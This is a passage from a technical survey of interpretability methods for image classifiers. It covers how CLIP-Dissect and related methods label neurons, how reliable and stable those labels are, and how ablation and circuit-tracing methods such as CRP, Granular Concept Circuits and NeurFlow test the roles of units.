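The first step does not involve the network under study, so a researcher can reuse the matrix for any network. CLIP-Dissect labelled five layers of ResNet-50 in about four minutes, while Network Dissection took more than four hours on the same hardware.

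The default similarity function is SoftWPMI, a soft version of weighted pointwise mutual information. Let p(t|x) be the probability that CLIP gives to concept t for image x when it chooses among all candidate concepts. Let m(x) be the probability that image x belongs to the neuron's set of examples. The similarity is

Σ log( 1 + m(x) · (p(t|x) − 1) ) − λ log p(t),

where the sum runs over the probing images. Oikarinen and Weng set m(x) to 0.998 for the neuron's top image, lowered it steadily to 0.97 for the 100th, and set it to zero for all others. The last group adds log 1 = 0, so only the top 100 images affect the sum. The summary function determines which images these are and in what order they come.

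Soft membership limits how much one mismatched image can lower a concept's score. If CLIP gives "snow" a probability of zero for the neuron's top image, that image contributes log(0.002), or about −6.2. An image at rank 100 would contribute log(0.03), or about −3.5. With full membership, m(x) = 1, one such image would contribute log 0 and rule out the concept.

The term λ log p(t), with λ set to 1, lowers the score of words that fit almost anything. CLIP-Dissect estimates p(t) by averaging over all the neurons in the layer, so a neuron's label can depend on the other neurons. If many neurons in a layer respond to snow, the term lowers the score of "snow" for each of them.

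### What the tests of CLIP-Dissect cover

Oikarinen and Weng tested the method on the 1,000 output neurons of ResNet-50, where each neuron's correct label is its class name. The table shows how often each similarity function picked exactly that name out of the 1,000. The average covers four probing sets.

| Similarity function | ImageNet validation images | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 15.9% | 10.4% |
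| Rank reordering | 89.8% | 68.4% |
| WPMI, top 28 images | 87.0% | 61.2% |
| SoftWPMI, top 100 images | 95.0% | 76.8% |

Cosine similarity probably does badly because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron. The results are good evidence for SoftWPMI but no evidence about the summary function, because an output neuron already has one number per image.

The method can also label a neuron correctly when none of the probing images show the concept. With images from CIFAR-100, which contains no dogs or birds, it named the right breed for 46 of 118 dog neurons and the right species for 22 of 59 bird neurons. It labelled two heron neurons correctly from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. A label can thus reflect CLIP's associations with the images as well as what they show.

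For hidden layers, Oikarinen and Weng asked crowd workers to rate how well descriptions matched each neuron's ten most activating images. The average rating was 3.57 out of 5, compared with 2.61 for randomly chosen words. Selecting a channel's top ten images requires a function that reduces each activation map to a single number, and the raters did not assess whether a different function would have selected different images.

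Oikarinen and Weng tested channel labels in ResNet-50's last hidden layer, where the network itself reduces each activation map to its mean. For each image, they found the channel that contributed most to the predicted class and guessed the class from that channel's label. They were right for 10.28% of images with CLIP-Dissect's labels and 3.36% with Network Dissection's. The low figures are not surprising, since a class score combines 2,048 channels and the largest contributor need not have the same label as the class.

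When Oikarinen and Weng compared CLIP-Dissect's labels with human descriptions of early channels in ResNet-152, they reduced each activation map to its maximum instead of its mean, because the people who wrote the descriptions had seen images chosen by maximum activation. CLIP-Dissect labelled many colours correctly, but it gave the label "zebra" to a channel that probably detects stripes and "underwater" to one that is probably closer to "blue". It also missed a channel that responds to white backgrounds. Oikarinen and Weng say the method's main limitation is that it loses spatial information. The whole-image comparison with CLIP also contributes to these errors, since a stripe detector and a zebra detector can have the same top images.

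### Concepts at different depths of vision Transformers

Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, used CLIP-Dissect to compare early and late layers of four vision Transformers, which share a structure of 12 blocks and 768-dimensional tokens but were trained differently. They defined neurons as the 768 outputs of each block's MLP, after its second linear map, rather than the 3,072 hidden units that Kwon and colleagues label. They probed the models with 113,305 images from ImageNet and Broden and took concept labels from the list of 20,000 English words.

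CLIP-Dissect gives every neuron a label, even when the match is poor, so Dorszewski and colleagues kept only neurons whose similarity score exceeded the average for their layer.

| Model | Training | Average threshold | Labelled neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT | Class labels | 0.17 | 317 |
| DINOv2 | Images without labels | 0.21 | 323 |
| CLIP | Images with captions | 0.17 | 309 |
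| MAE | Filling in masked patches | 0.17 | 331 |

Somewhat less than half of a layer's neurons usually pass a threshold set at the layer's average, whether the labels are good or bad, so these counts do not show that about 40% of the neurons are interpretable. Oikarinen and Weng had instead used human ratings to choose a fixed threshold of 0.16, and 77.8% of the ResNet-50 neurons they studied passed it. Dorszewski and colleagues acknowledge that their average-based rule can hide differences in interpretability between layers and models, but say they wanted to compare similar numbers of neurons.

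In all four Transformers, colours were the largest category in the first block and had almost disappeared by the last. Textures and materials were most common in early and middle blocks, while objects, animals and plants dominated late ones. The number of distinct labels rose from fewer than 100 in early layers to about twice as many in late layers. Nineteen neurons in the first block of the supervised ViT were labelled "green", whereas most labels in late blocks appeared only once or twice.

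The labels also depended on training. In MAE's middle blocks, almost half of the labelled neurons had texture or material labels. In CLIP's late blocks, about a quarter of the labels were activities such as golf or cooking, possibly because captions often mention what people are doing. Fine-tuning three of the models on birds or blood cells generally reduced the number of distinct labels in late layers.

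The shift from colours to objects is unlikely to come from CLIP-Dissect's tendency to assign overly specific labels, such as "zebra" for stripes, because that would make early layers look more advanced than they are. The exact proportions are less certain, because Dorszewski and colleagues sorted 1,450 words into categories using two chatbots and their own judgement.

The paper does not name the summary function used for the Transformers. It describes the second step only as recording each neuron's activation for every image, using the original CLIP-Dissect code with minor changes. The label "Green" could therefore describe a neuron's class-token value or its average over tokens. The difference matters especially in the first block, where the class token has gone through only one attention step.

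Dorszewski and colleagues found a similar progression in ResNet-50, but the results aren't directly comparable with those for the Transformers. They sampled five layers of the CNN, with between 64 and 2,048 channels, and twelve layers of constant width in the Transformers. The five CNN layers had 32, 92, 209, 423 and 893 labelled channels, so a rise in distinct concepts could reflect wider layers. The training data also differed, with ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the supervised ViT on a much larger version of ImageNet, and DINOv2 on 142 million unlabelled images.

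The CNN and Transformer neurons are read at more comparable points than their names suggest. Dorszewski and colleagues describe their CNN neurons as outputs of the last convolution in a residual block. In ResNet-50, this is a 1 × 1 convolution whose output is added to the block's input, much as a Transformer adds the MLP's output to the residual stream. The comparison supports the broad finding that both kinds of network move from colours to objects. It is weaker evidence that ResNet-50 focuses more on textures in its middle layers, because that difference could come from the training data or from how the two networks' layers are matched.

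### A neuron as a function from images to numbers

Yan and colleagues formalise this kind of labelling by defining a neuron representation as a function f that takes an image and returns one number. A channel doesn't meet this definition until a researcher chooses a function to summarise its activation map. In the 16-position example, the mean (f₁) and the maximum (f₂) of the same channel are different neurons under this definition, because f₁(A) < f₁(B) but f₂(A) > f₂(B).

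A researcher can measure the similarity between f and a concept only on a sample of images, so the concept that matches best may do so by chance. Yan and colleagues compare labelling a neuron to machine learning in reverse, since the researcher searches for a human concept that matches the network rather than a network that matches human labels. This lets them use statistical learning theory to limit the error.

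Take accuracy as the similarity, meaning the share of images on which a thresholded neuron and a concept agree. With n independently sampled images and |C| candidate concepts, the measured similarity of every concept lies within

r = √( log(2|C|/δ) / 2n )

of its true value, with probability at least 1 − δ. The chosen concept's true similarity is then at most 2r below that of the best candidate. With 20,000 concepts, 50,000 images and δ = 0.05, r is 0.012 and the possible loss is 0.023. With only 1,000 images, the possible loss is 0.165. The number of concepts has less influence because it appears inside the logarithm.

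The error also depends on the similarity measure. AUROC is the probability that an image with the concept activates the neuron more than an image without it. For AUROC, the limit is much looser when the concept is rare. If one image in 1,000 contains the concept, r is about 32 times as large as for accuracy. For IoU between sets of images, only images that activate the neuron or contain the concept count towards n.

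Yan and colleagues checked the theory in simulations with 1,000 random data sets per setting. Accuracy converged fastest for both a common and a rare concept. AUROC was second fastest for the common concept but much slower than precision and IoU for the rare one. In another simulation with 1,000 candidate concepts, the loss from choosing the wrong concept shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as the theory predicts.

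Fast convergence doesn't make accuracy a good measure for labelling. In the simulation with the rare concept, the neuron is active on 5% of images and the concept appears in 0.1%. The neuron is active on 90% of the images that contain the concept, and the accuracy is 95.08%. An empty concept, one that never appears, would score 95% because the neuron is inactive on 95% of images. The difference of 0.0008 is far smaller than the possible loss of 0.023 in the calculation above, so the guarantee could hold even if the method chose the empty concept.

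The guarantee applies to f after the researcher has fixed the summary function, so it can hold for the label "bird" when that function is the maximum and for "fabric" when it is the mean. The guarantee also assumes independent samples. Neighbouring pixels usually show the same thing, so a method that compares pixels cannot count each pixel as an independent sample.

### How stable the labels are

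To test whether a label depends on the particular images used, Yan and colleagues resample the probing images with replacement 100 times and label the neuron again each time. They then collect labels, starting with the most frequent, until these cover at least 95 of the 100 runs.

A second theorem gives a lower bound on the probability that this collection contains the right concept. It requires the right concept to be on the candidate list and to beat every other candidate by a fixed margin. The second condition may be hard to meet when the candidates are 20,000 English words, many of which have near-synonyms.

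The next table shows how often the most frequent label appeared and how many labels it took on average to cover 90% of the runs. ConvNeXt-Base is a more recent CNN.

| Network | CLIP-Dissect, top label | Network Dissection, top label | CLIP-Dissect, labels needed | Network Dissection, labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 66.9% | 79.2% | 3.11 | 2.08 |
| ViT-B/16 | 51.2% | 91.3% | 5.93 | 1.34 |
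| ConvNeXt-Base | 53.7% | 27.8% | 5.61 | 6.99 |

On ResNet-50, Network Dissection is more stable, possibly because it uses the location of the activation as well as its strength. This explanation does not fit ConvNeXt-Base, where Network Dissection's top label appeared in just over a quarter of the runs.

A stable label can also be wrong, since a method that labeled every neuron "sky" would be perfectly stable. The 91.3% for ViT-B/16 needs particular care because Yan and colleagues arranged the patch tokens in a grid to apply Network Dissection, and their examples come from the last encoder layer. The patch values in that layer do not affect a prediction that uses only the class token.

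### Activations below the top

A unit may be labelled "skyscraper" because the images that activate it most show skyscrapers, but this does not mean that every image that activates it shows one. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024) measured the difference in a ResNet50V2 trained to classify scenes. It used the 64 neurons of the last hidden layer, which need no summary function because each outputs a single number.

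Neuron 22, labelled "skyscraper", was active on 99.4% of web images of skyscrapers, but also on 54.9% of images without them. Requiring neurons 22, 54 and 63 to be active together lowered these rates to 95.4% and 29.1%. Raising the threshold also reduced false positives. The "central reservation" neuron was active on 85.0% of images without a central reservation, but exceeded 60% of its highest recorded value on only 2.9% of them. These rates depend on the images used. On photographs from ADE20K, a collection of annotated scenes, the same neuron was active on 44.9% of images without a central reservation.

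Lower activations also affect the network's output. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) set each channel of ResNet-50 to zero in turn and measured the change in accuracy and loss on 50,000 ImageNet images. They ranked the images by the channel's mean activation and calculated how much of the channel's total effect came from the highest-ranked images.

| Top images included | First convolution | Last stage | All channels |
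|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% (15 images) | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| 0.2% (100 images) | 0.32% | 2.01% | 1.52% |
| 2% | 2.74% | 13.59% | 10.22% |
| 10% | 12.42% | 39.38% | 31.42% |
| 50% | 55.23% | 84.55% | 77.46% |

The 100 images that CLIP-Dissect uses account for only 1.52% of the average channel's total effect, although the effect on each is almost eight times that on an average image. The total adds up the size of changes in either direction, so it includes images on which the channel made the prediction worse. The ranking uses the mean of each activation map, and using the maximum could change these shares.

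A label based on top images is often insufficient because lower activations are not just weaker responses to the same concept. In their first paper, Oikarinen and Weng found that descriptions fitted the top 0.1% of images well, but many images in the top 1% or 5% were only loosely related, although colours stayed more consistent than objects.

Their solution is to describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts:

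s(x) = w₁ · P(c₁|x) + w₂ · P(c₂|x) + …

Here P(c|x) is the probability that image x contains concept c. It comes from human labels or from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP that can assign high probabilities to several concepts in one image. Oikarinen and Weng fit the weights to the neuron's mean activation on 70% of the probing images, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. They then add concepts one at a time, stopping at ten, or earlier if the next concept would improve the prediction too little.

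For channel 136 in ResNet-50's last stage, the explanation starts with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. If an image has a probability of 0.9 for "ski", 0.1 for "sled" and zero for "snowmobile", these terms contribute 2.54 to the predicted activation. Snow and skiing produce the channel's highest activations, but dog-like animals produce some of its lower ones, and a single label based on the top images would miss them. Channel 140 is more uniform and responds to different kinds of birds at different activation levels.

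This format also lets researchers test an explanation on new images. A second SigLIP model estimates the concept probabilities, the formula predicts the activation, and the researchers compare the prediction with the real activation. Oikarinen and Weng also put the predicted activations back into the network to see how well they preserve its output. On this test, they report scores more than three times those of earlier explanations. Some of the gain is expected because they fitted the weights to the full range of activations, while the earlier methods produced a single description.

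The mean suits a linear explanation better than the maximum because it combines responses from different parts of the image. If skiers fill one part and a dog another, both responses add to the mean, whereas the maximum keeps only the stronger one. The explanation still predicts one number per image, so it cannot show which part of the image each term describes.

### Neurons that respond to a missing concept

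Top images are also a poor guide to neurons that encode the absence of a concept. Hesse and colleagues show that a network can build such a neuron from a positive connection to one concept and a negative connection to another. Suppose a neuron's value before ReLU is 3 × fur − 2 × snout, where "snout" means the snout of a different breed. An image with fur and no such snout gives 3, and one with both gives 1. The top images all show fur, so the natural label is "fur", and a viewer can't tell from them that the snout lowers the response.

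Hesse and colleagues found this pattern in a small CNN they trained to detect whether an image contained a green pixel. The output for "no green pixel" had a positive connection to a channel for red and blue pixels and a negative connection to a channel for green. The patches that activated this output most contained only the other colours, while the green pixel appeared in the patches that activated it least.

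They then tested the final layers of three ImageNet networks. For each neuron, they took the 100 most activating images, pasted a 48 × 48 pixel patch into a random corner and measured the activation again. The table gives the average over neurons.

| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
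| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

In the two CNNs, the least activating patches lowered the response by 68% and 83%, while random patches lowered it by only about 10%. Covering a corner or adding an artificial edge therefore cannot explain most of the drop. The evidence for the ViT is weaker. Its least activating patches lowered the response somewhat more than random ones did, but even the most activating patches did not raise it, so pasting patches may be a poor way to test that network.

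The ResNet-50 examples suggest that such neurons can help separate similar classes. One channel that matters for recognising Border Collies responds to features of that breed, while features of Leonbergers, another dog breed, suppress it. Hesse and colleagues show only a few examples and do not establish how often networks use absences in this way.

The summary function can hide this suppression even when the map shows it. Suppose a unit has the value 1 at all 16 positions, and adding a snout changes one of them to −8. The mean before ReLU falls from 1 to 0.44. ReLU changes the −8 to zero, so the mean after ReLU is 0.94. The maximum is 1 in both cases. In a real network, the snout may also lower the values at other positions, but the maximum will not reflect the change as long as one position keeps its strong response.

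Linear explanations cover the whole range of recorded activations, but Hesse and colleagues point out that in networks with ReLU, these are recorded after ReLU has set negative values to zero. An image that suppresses a neuron can therefore produce the same recorded value as one that leaves it inactive. Hesse and colleagues recommend recording values before the activation function and examining the least activating images as well as the most activating ones.

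## Removing units and tracing concepts between layers

A label describes which images activate a unit, but the network may make little use of that unit. To find out, researchers change the unit's activation and measure the effect on a later layer or on the predicted class. Usually they set the activation to zero, which is called ablation. The number of values they set to zero depends on what counts as the unit.

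### What ablation sets to zero

In ResNet-50's last stage, ablating a neuron means zeroing 49 values if the neuron is a channel, and one value if it is a channel at one position. A Transformer has more options because a researcher can choose whether to include the class token. The table lists the options for a layer of MLP hidden units in ViT-B/16.

| Activations set to zero | Number of values | What a drop in accuracy would show |
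|---|---|---|
| One hidden unit at every token | 197 | The unit matters somewhere |
| One hidden unit at the patch tokens | 196 | The unit matters for processing patches |
| One hidden unit at the class token | 1 | The unit matters for the class token directly |
| One hidden unit at one patch | 1 | The unit's response at that place matters |
| All hidden units at one patch | 3,072 | The MLP's output at that place matters |

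The patch-only option has no effect in the last block of a model that classifies from the class token.

The effect of a unit can also differ from one patch of the image to another. In a network that generates pictures of churches, Bau and colleagues switched on 20 "door" channels at chosen positions. A door appeared where it made sense, such as in place of a window, but not on a tree or in the sky. The channels and their values were the same each time, so the result depended on what surrounded the chosen position. An experiment that changes a channel everywhere at once cannot reveal such differences.

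The effect of ablating a channel also depends on the reading point. In the earlier ResNet example, the last filter in a block gave −0.8 at one position and the block's input added 1.5, for an output of 0.7. Zeroing the filter's value before the addition raises the output to 1.5, while zeroing the output itself lowers it to 0. Either operation could be described as "ablating channel 17".

In a Transformer, MLP hidden units are easier to remove cleanly than dimensions of the residual stream. Zeroing a hidden unit removes the vector it would have added to each token and leaves the rest of that block's sum unchanged. Zeroing a residual dimension removes everything earlier blocks wrote there, but later blocks can write to it again. Zeroing the dimension also changes the other dimensions through layer normalisation. Without the learned scale and offset, layer normalisation turns a token with the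 values (10, 1, 2, 3) into (1.70, −0.85, −0.57, −0.28). If only the first value is set to zero, the result is (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34), in which the last two values have also changed sign.

To remove a whole patch representation completely, a researcher has to exclude its token from attention. A token set to zeros still receives some attention weight, so the averages computed for the other tokens include a blank patch.

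### Zero, the mean and other replacements

Removing a unit by setting its activation to zero can give later layers an abnormal value. If the unit's activations always lie between 5 and 7, those layers have never received a zero from it. *Circuit Breaking* (2023), a paper on language models, points out that such a value can act as a strong signal of its own. The common alternative is to replace the activation with its mean over a set of inputs. In this example the mean would be about 6, a normal value that carries no information about the current image.

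For a channel after ReLU, the mean may be a less typical value than zero. Suppose a snow channel has the value 8 at 10% of positions and zero at the rest. Its mean, 0.8, never occurs. Zeroing the channel removes its snow signal from the next layer's input, while setting it to the mean gives every position a weak snow signal. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) compared the two methods in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and found that zeroing did significantly less damage.

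That comparison used a separate mean for each entry of the activation map, but "replacing the channel with its mean" can also refer to using a single mean for the whole channel. The choice of unit can change the result. If a channel responds along the left border, its means are high there and low elsewhere, so entry-by-entry replacement preserves the border pattern, while a single mean would erase it.

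In Transformers, the choice between zero and mean ablation seems to matter most for units whose mean activation is far from zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models* (2025) measured how much performance fell under each kind of ablation. The correlation between the two sets of results was at least 0.988 in five language models with mean activations close to zero, but 0.541 in GPT2, where the means often differ significantly from zero. Checking a unit's mean activation would be an easy precaution in an image network as well.

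The replacement value can also change the apparent size of a circuit, which is a set of connected units that together carry out part of the computation. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) had to keep more components to preserve performance when it set the rest to zero than when it set them to their means. It attributes the difference to zeroed components that write to the residual stream, since zeroing them can push later components outside their normal range.

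Some methods developed for language models need adapting for ViTs. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) computes a separate mean for each token position and leaves the first token unchanged, because that token's activation does not depend on the input. The class token also comes first in its sequence, but it receives information about the image through attention, so leaving it unchanged would preserve much of the unit's effect.

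Other replacements include the unit's value on a different input and a constant chosen to minimize the model's loss. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists both and describes zero as an arbitrary value for the model. A value from another image is one the unit actually takes, though it may not fit with the activations around it.

### Removing channels from a scene classifier

Bau and colleagues used zero ablation to test whether the labelled channels in their VGG-16 scene classifier affect its decisions. They zeroed each of the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer in turn, without retraining, and measured how accurately the network could still tell one class from all the others, where guessing gives 50%.

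For "ski resort", the four channels whose removal reduced accuracy the most were labelled snow, mountains, houses and trees. Bau and colleagues then removed channels in groups. They ranked the channels on training images and measured accuracy on separate ones.

| Channels removed | Ski resort against the rest | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
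| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The other classes gave similar results. Removing a class's 20 most important channels lowered its two-way accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. A small set of channels therefore accounts for most of the last convolutional layer's contribution to any one class.

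The 20 channels also matter for classes other than ski resorts. If all 365 classes are equally common in the test images, misclassifying every ski resort would lower overall accuracy by at most 0.27 points. Removing the channels lowered it by 0.7 points, so accuracy on other classes must have fallen too. Bau and colleagues also found that the channels that most closely match a concept tend to be important for many classes, which makes sense for a snow or tree detector.

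Removing channels one at a time can miss those that are redundant with each other. Suppose a later unit adds the values of two channels and caps the sum at 1. If both channels have the value 1, removing either one leaves the output at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found pairs of units whose joint removal hurt classification more than the two single removals combined.

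These experiments show that the snow channel matters for ski resorts, but not that its response to snow is the reason, because zeroing the channel also removes its values at positions without snow. A stricter test would zero the channel only where the picture contains snow and compare the result with zeroing it everywhere else.

### Masking relevance along the channel axis

Ablation requires running the network again for every unit or group. The method in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) instead leaves the activations intact and restricts a calculation that runs backwards from the prediction.

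The calculation, called layer-wise relevance propagation, starts with the score for a class and divides it among the entries of the layer below, then divides those shares among the next layer down, until it reaches the pixels. An entry's share is its relevance. Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) adds a mask that lets relevance through only at chosen channels. For an entry at position (p, q) in channel j, the relevance passed to entry i in the layer below is

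R(i ← (p, q, j)) = [ z(i, (p, q, j)) / z(p, q, j) ] · Σ δ(j, c) · R(p, q, j).

Here z(p, q, j) is the entry's value before the activation function, and z(i, (p, q, j)) is the part of it that came from entry i. The sum runs over the chosen channels c, and δ(j, c) is 1 if j and c are the same channel and 0 otherwise.

For example, a layer might have a "fur" channel with relevance 3 at one position and 1 at another, and an "eye" channel with relevance 2 and 0 at the same positions. Choosing "fur" keeps the 3 and the 1 and discards the 2. If the fur entry with relevance 3 has a value of 4, with 3 coming from one entry in the layer below and 1 from another, its relevance is split between them as 2.25 and 0.75. The resulting pixel map shows where the fur evidence for "dog" lies, and its values add up to the fur channel's total relevance, 3 + 1 = 4.

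The mask depends on j but not on p or q, so it keeps or discards a channel at every position. Achtibat and colleagues justify this by treating convolutional filters as spatially invariant. They also assume, for simplicity, that each channel represents exactly one concept. If a channel responds to both snow and dogs, its map mixes the evidence for the two.

CRP can also link channels in neighbouring layers by summing the relevance that passes from one channel to another over all positions in both layers. In a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, channel 102 of a late layer responded to animals on branches. For a photograph of a bee-eater, a colourful bird, much of this channel's relevance went to earlier channels for horizontal wood and bright feathers. Such links apply only to the photograph and class being explained.

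Achtibat and colleagues combined CRP with ablation to study a watermark in a photograph of a safe. They set the 20 filters most relevant at the watermark to zero, one after another, and recorded how the network's confidence changed. The filters contributed to the prediction but did not determine it. One of them, filter 361, also helped the network recognize other classes whose photographs often carry watermarks, and it responded to legitimate features such as a puma's whiskers and a spider's web. Permanently removing this filter would reduce the network's reliance on watermarks but could also impair its use of those legitimate features.

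### How Granular Concept Circuits connect neurons

CRP works backwards from a class, so it finds only what is relevant to that class. In *Granular Concept Circuits*, Kwon and colleagues start from an active neuron and work forwards, so they can trace a concept such as a blue tone whether or not it matters for the prediction. Each circuit is a set of the channels and MLP hidden units described earlier, joined by links between neighbouring layers.

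The method starts with a query image and looks for root neurons, which respond unusually strongly to it. A neuron is a root if the query's activation ranks in the top 1% of that neuron's activations across all images. With 50,000 images, the query has to be among the 500 that activate the neuron most. Loosening the threshold to 10% produces more circuits, but some of them may have little to do with the query.

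Next, the method sets the source neuron, at first the root, to zero and measures the change in each neuron of the next layer. If a(t) is the activation of target t with the source intact, and a′(t) its activation with the source at zero, then

D(t) = max(0, a(t) − a′(t)),

S_NS(t) = D(t) / Σ D,

where the sum runs over all targets. S_NS is the Neuron Sensitivity Score. Suppose removing the source changes three targets so that a − a′ is 2, −1 and 0.5. The negative change becomes zero, the remaining changes add up to 2.5, and the scores are 0.8, 0 and 0.2.

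A target can depend strongly on a source without having anything recognisable in common with it, so Kwon and colleagues add the Semantic Flow Score. They collect the k images that activate the source most and the k that activate the target most. The score is the share of the source's images that are also in the target's set. If k is 50 and the two sets have 20 images in common, the score is 20/50 = 0.4.

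The method creates a link if both scores pass their thresholds. It sets the sensitivity threshold using peak-over-threshold, a statistical technique that models the upper tail of the scores to find unusually large values. Kwon and colleagues recommend starting that tail at the 90th to 95th percentile. The threshold for semantic flow is the average score over all neurons in the target layer. If the thresholds in the example were 0.5 and 0.2, the source would gain a link to the first target.

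Every newly linked target then becomes a source, and the method repeats the two tests on the following layer until no more targets pass. The result is one circuit. Repeating the search from every root gives the full set of circuits for the image. A photograph of a scoreboard produced 17, including circuits for sky, flags and a clock. In ResNet-50, a circuit for a photograph of a peacock began with broad blue tones and led to blue patterns on decorative objects.

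### What the two scores can miss

In the example, the second target rose by 1 when the source was removed, so the source was suppressing it. Setting negative changes to zero deletes all such links. The circuits therefore cannot show the neurons Hesse and colleagues describe, which respond to fur but are suppressed by the wrong kind of snout.

The sensitivity score also measures a target's share of the change, regardless of how large the change is. Changes of 0.002, −0.001 and 0.0005 give the same scores as changes of 2, −1 and 0.5, so a source with almost no effect on the next layer can still have a target with a score of 0.8.

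Each target has an activation map, so the changes also have to be reduced to a single number, and the formula does not specify how. If a target's activation falls by 2 at one position and rises by 2 at another, averaging first gives a change of 0 and no link, while setting the negative value to zero and then averaging gives 1. This choice determines whether a source that moves a response from one place to another counts as influential.

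Semantic flow measures whether two neurons respond to the same images, which they can do while detecting different concepts. A snow detector and a ski detector would share many top images, although their activation maps would highlight different things. The overlap in the example is still far above chance, since two random sets of 50 images out of 50,000 would share 0.05 images on average. But an above-average score can be a weak requirement, because most pairs of neurons in a layer may have almost no overlap.

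Links between neighbouring layers don't capture every effect in networks with residual connections. An MLP hidden unit in block 4 adds its vector to the residual stream, and blocks 6 and 7 can receive that vector directly as well as through block 5. If no neuron in block 5 passes both tests, the search stops there, even if the unit strongly affects block 7.

### What happens when the circuits are removed

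Kwon and colleagues tested the circuits by zeroing every neuron in them and measuring the average logit, the class score before the network converts scores to probabilities. For comparison, they zeroed the same number of random neurons, and the same number from outside the circuits. The table gives the averages over 100 ImageNet images.

| Network | Intact | Circuits removed | Random neurons removed | Neurons outside circuits removed |
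|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 17.17 | 6.41 | 15.66 | 16.12 |
| ResNet-101 | 17.46 | 6.18 | 13.80 | 14.58 |
| VGG-19 | 20.94 | 12.93 | 19.03 | 19.93 |
| MobileNetV3 | 17.34 | 12.95 | 15.01 | 15.88 |
| Average fall | – | 8.61 | 2.35 | 1.60 |

The average falls in the last row are calculated from the other entries. For neurons outside the circuits, this gives 1.60, but Kwon and colleagues print 1.74. They also describe the falls as percentage points, although logits are not percentages. Neither error changes the main result that, in all four CNNs, removing the circuits lowered the logit much more than removing the same number of other neurons. The fall from removing the circuits was smaller in MobileNetV3 (4.39) than in ResNet-101 (11.28).

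For Transformers, the measure was accuracy.

| Network | Intact | Circuits removed | Random neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 76.61% | 58.47% | 77.19% |
| Swin-T | 81.92% | 36.92% | 81.34% |
| CLIP-ViT | 62.19% | 23.78% | 59.75% |
| Average | 73.57% | 39.72% | 72.76% |

Removing the circuits lowered accuracy by 33.85 points on average, compared with 0.81 for random neurons. ViT-B/32 lost 18.14 points, the least of the three, and removing random neurons slightly raised its accuracy.

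A fall of 8.61 in a logit and a fall of 33.85 points in accuracy are not comparable, because a prediction depends on which class has the highest logit. If the correct class's logit falls from 10 to 4 and its closest rival's falls from 6 to 0, the prediction stays correct. If the correct class's logit falls from 10 to 9.8 while a rival's stays at 9.9, the prediction becomes wrong. Kwon and colleagues switched to accuracy because layer normalisation in a Transformer can suppress differences in logits even when the decision changes.

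Using the same measure for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 would not make their results fully comparable. In ResNet-50, the method removes a channel from a block's output, including what earlier blocks contributed to that channel. In ViT-B/32, it removes one MLP hidden unit's contribution and leaves the rest of the residual stream in place. Removing a channel is a larger intervention per neuron, so the two kinds of network could lose different amounts of accuracy even if concepts were equally concentrated in both.

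The random baseline may also exaggerate the circuits' importance. A root neuron is by definition highly active on the query image, whereas a random neuron may already be near zero, so zeroing it changes little. Comparing the circuits with equally active neurons outside them would show how much the two connection scores add to the choice of roots.

One of the paper's checks supports the same conclusion. In ResNet-50, lowering the sensitivity percentile from 95 to 60 should add many more neurons to the circuits, but logits fell by a broadly similar amount. Kwon and colleagues suggest that only a small part of the network responds to a given image and that the additional neurons are redundant. It is also possible that most of the fall comes from removing the roots, which are the same at every threshold.

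In a separate test of the links in ResNet-50's last block, removing those with the highest sensitivity scores hurt performance, and restoring them improved it. An earlier method that ranks links by activation times gradient produced slightly steeper curves, so the sensitivity score was not clearly better at identifying important links. In a survey of 33 people, more than 90% found the connections appropriate, and 70% thought the circuits captured more meaningful and diverse concepts than circuits from a method whose nodes are concept vectors.

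### NeurFlow and groups of neurons

Semantic flow compares a source with a target. In *NeurFlow*, Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025) ask more directly whether the target still responds to the same things when the source is removed. They define a neuron as a feature map or a unit in a linear layer, and its concept as the 50 image patches that activate it most. These patches are crops from photographs of one class, so the concept is limited to what appears in that class.

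The core concept neurons of a target are the neurons in the previous layer whose removal most changes the target's top patches. If removing a set of 16 neurons leaves only 10 of the target's 50 patches in its new top 50, that set defines the target's concept better than one that leaves 40. Testing every set of 16 is not feasible, so Cao and colleagues use integrated gradients to estimate the influence of each neuron in the previous layer, called a source. The method raises the source's activation from zero to its actual value in small steps, averages the rate at which the target responds, and multiplies that average by the source's actual activation. They keep the 16 sources with the largest influence, positive or negative.

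NeurFlow handles polysemantic neurons by clustering a target's top patches according to the average activations they produce in the previous layer, which might separate petals from insect wings. Each source then gets a separate weight for each cluster. If three sources have influence scores of 2, −1 and 0.5 for the petal cluster, NeurFlow divides each score by the sum of their absolute values, 3.5, giving 0.57, −0.29 and 0.14. Unlike the sensitivity score, this keeps the inhibitory source. Finally, NeurFlow groups neurons that have similar clusters, and one neuron can belong to several groups.

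Cao and colleagues tested the shortcut on ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet by comparing its choices with random sets of the same size. Removing the chosen neurons nearly always changed the target's top patches more than removing random ones. For single neurons, the estimated influence correlated with the actual change at above 0.6 in every layer they tested, but the correlation weakened as the sets grew. In one late layer of GoogLeNet, removing the core neurons also reduced classification accuracy to almost zero, while removing random neurons had little effect.

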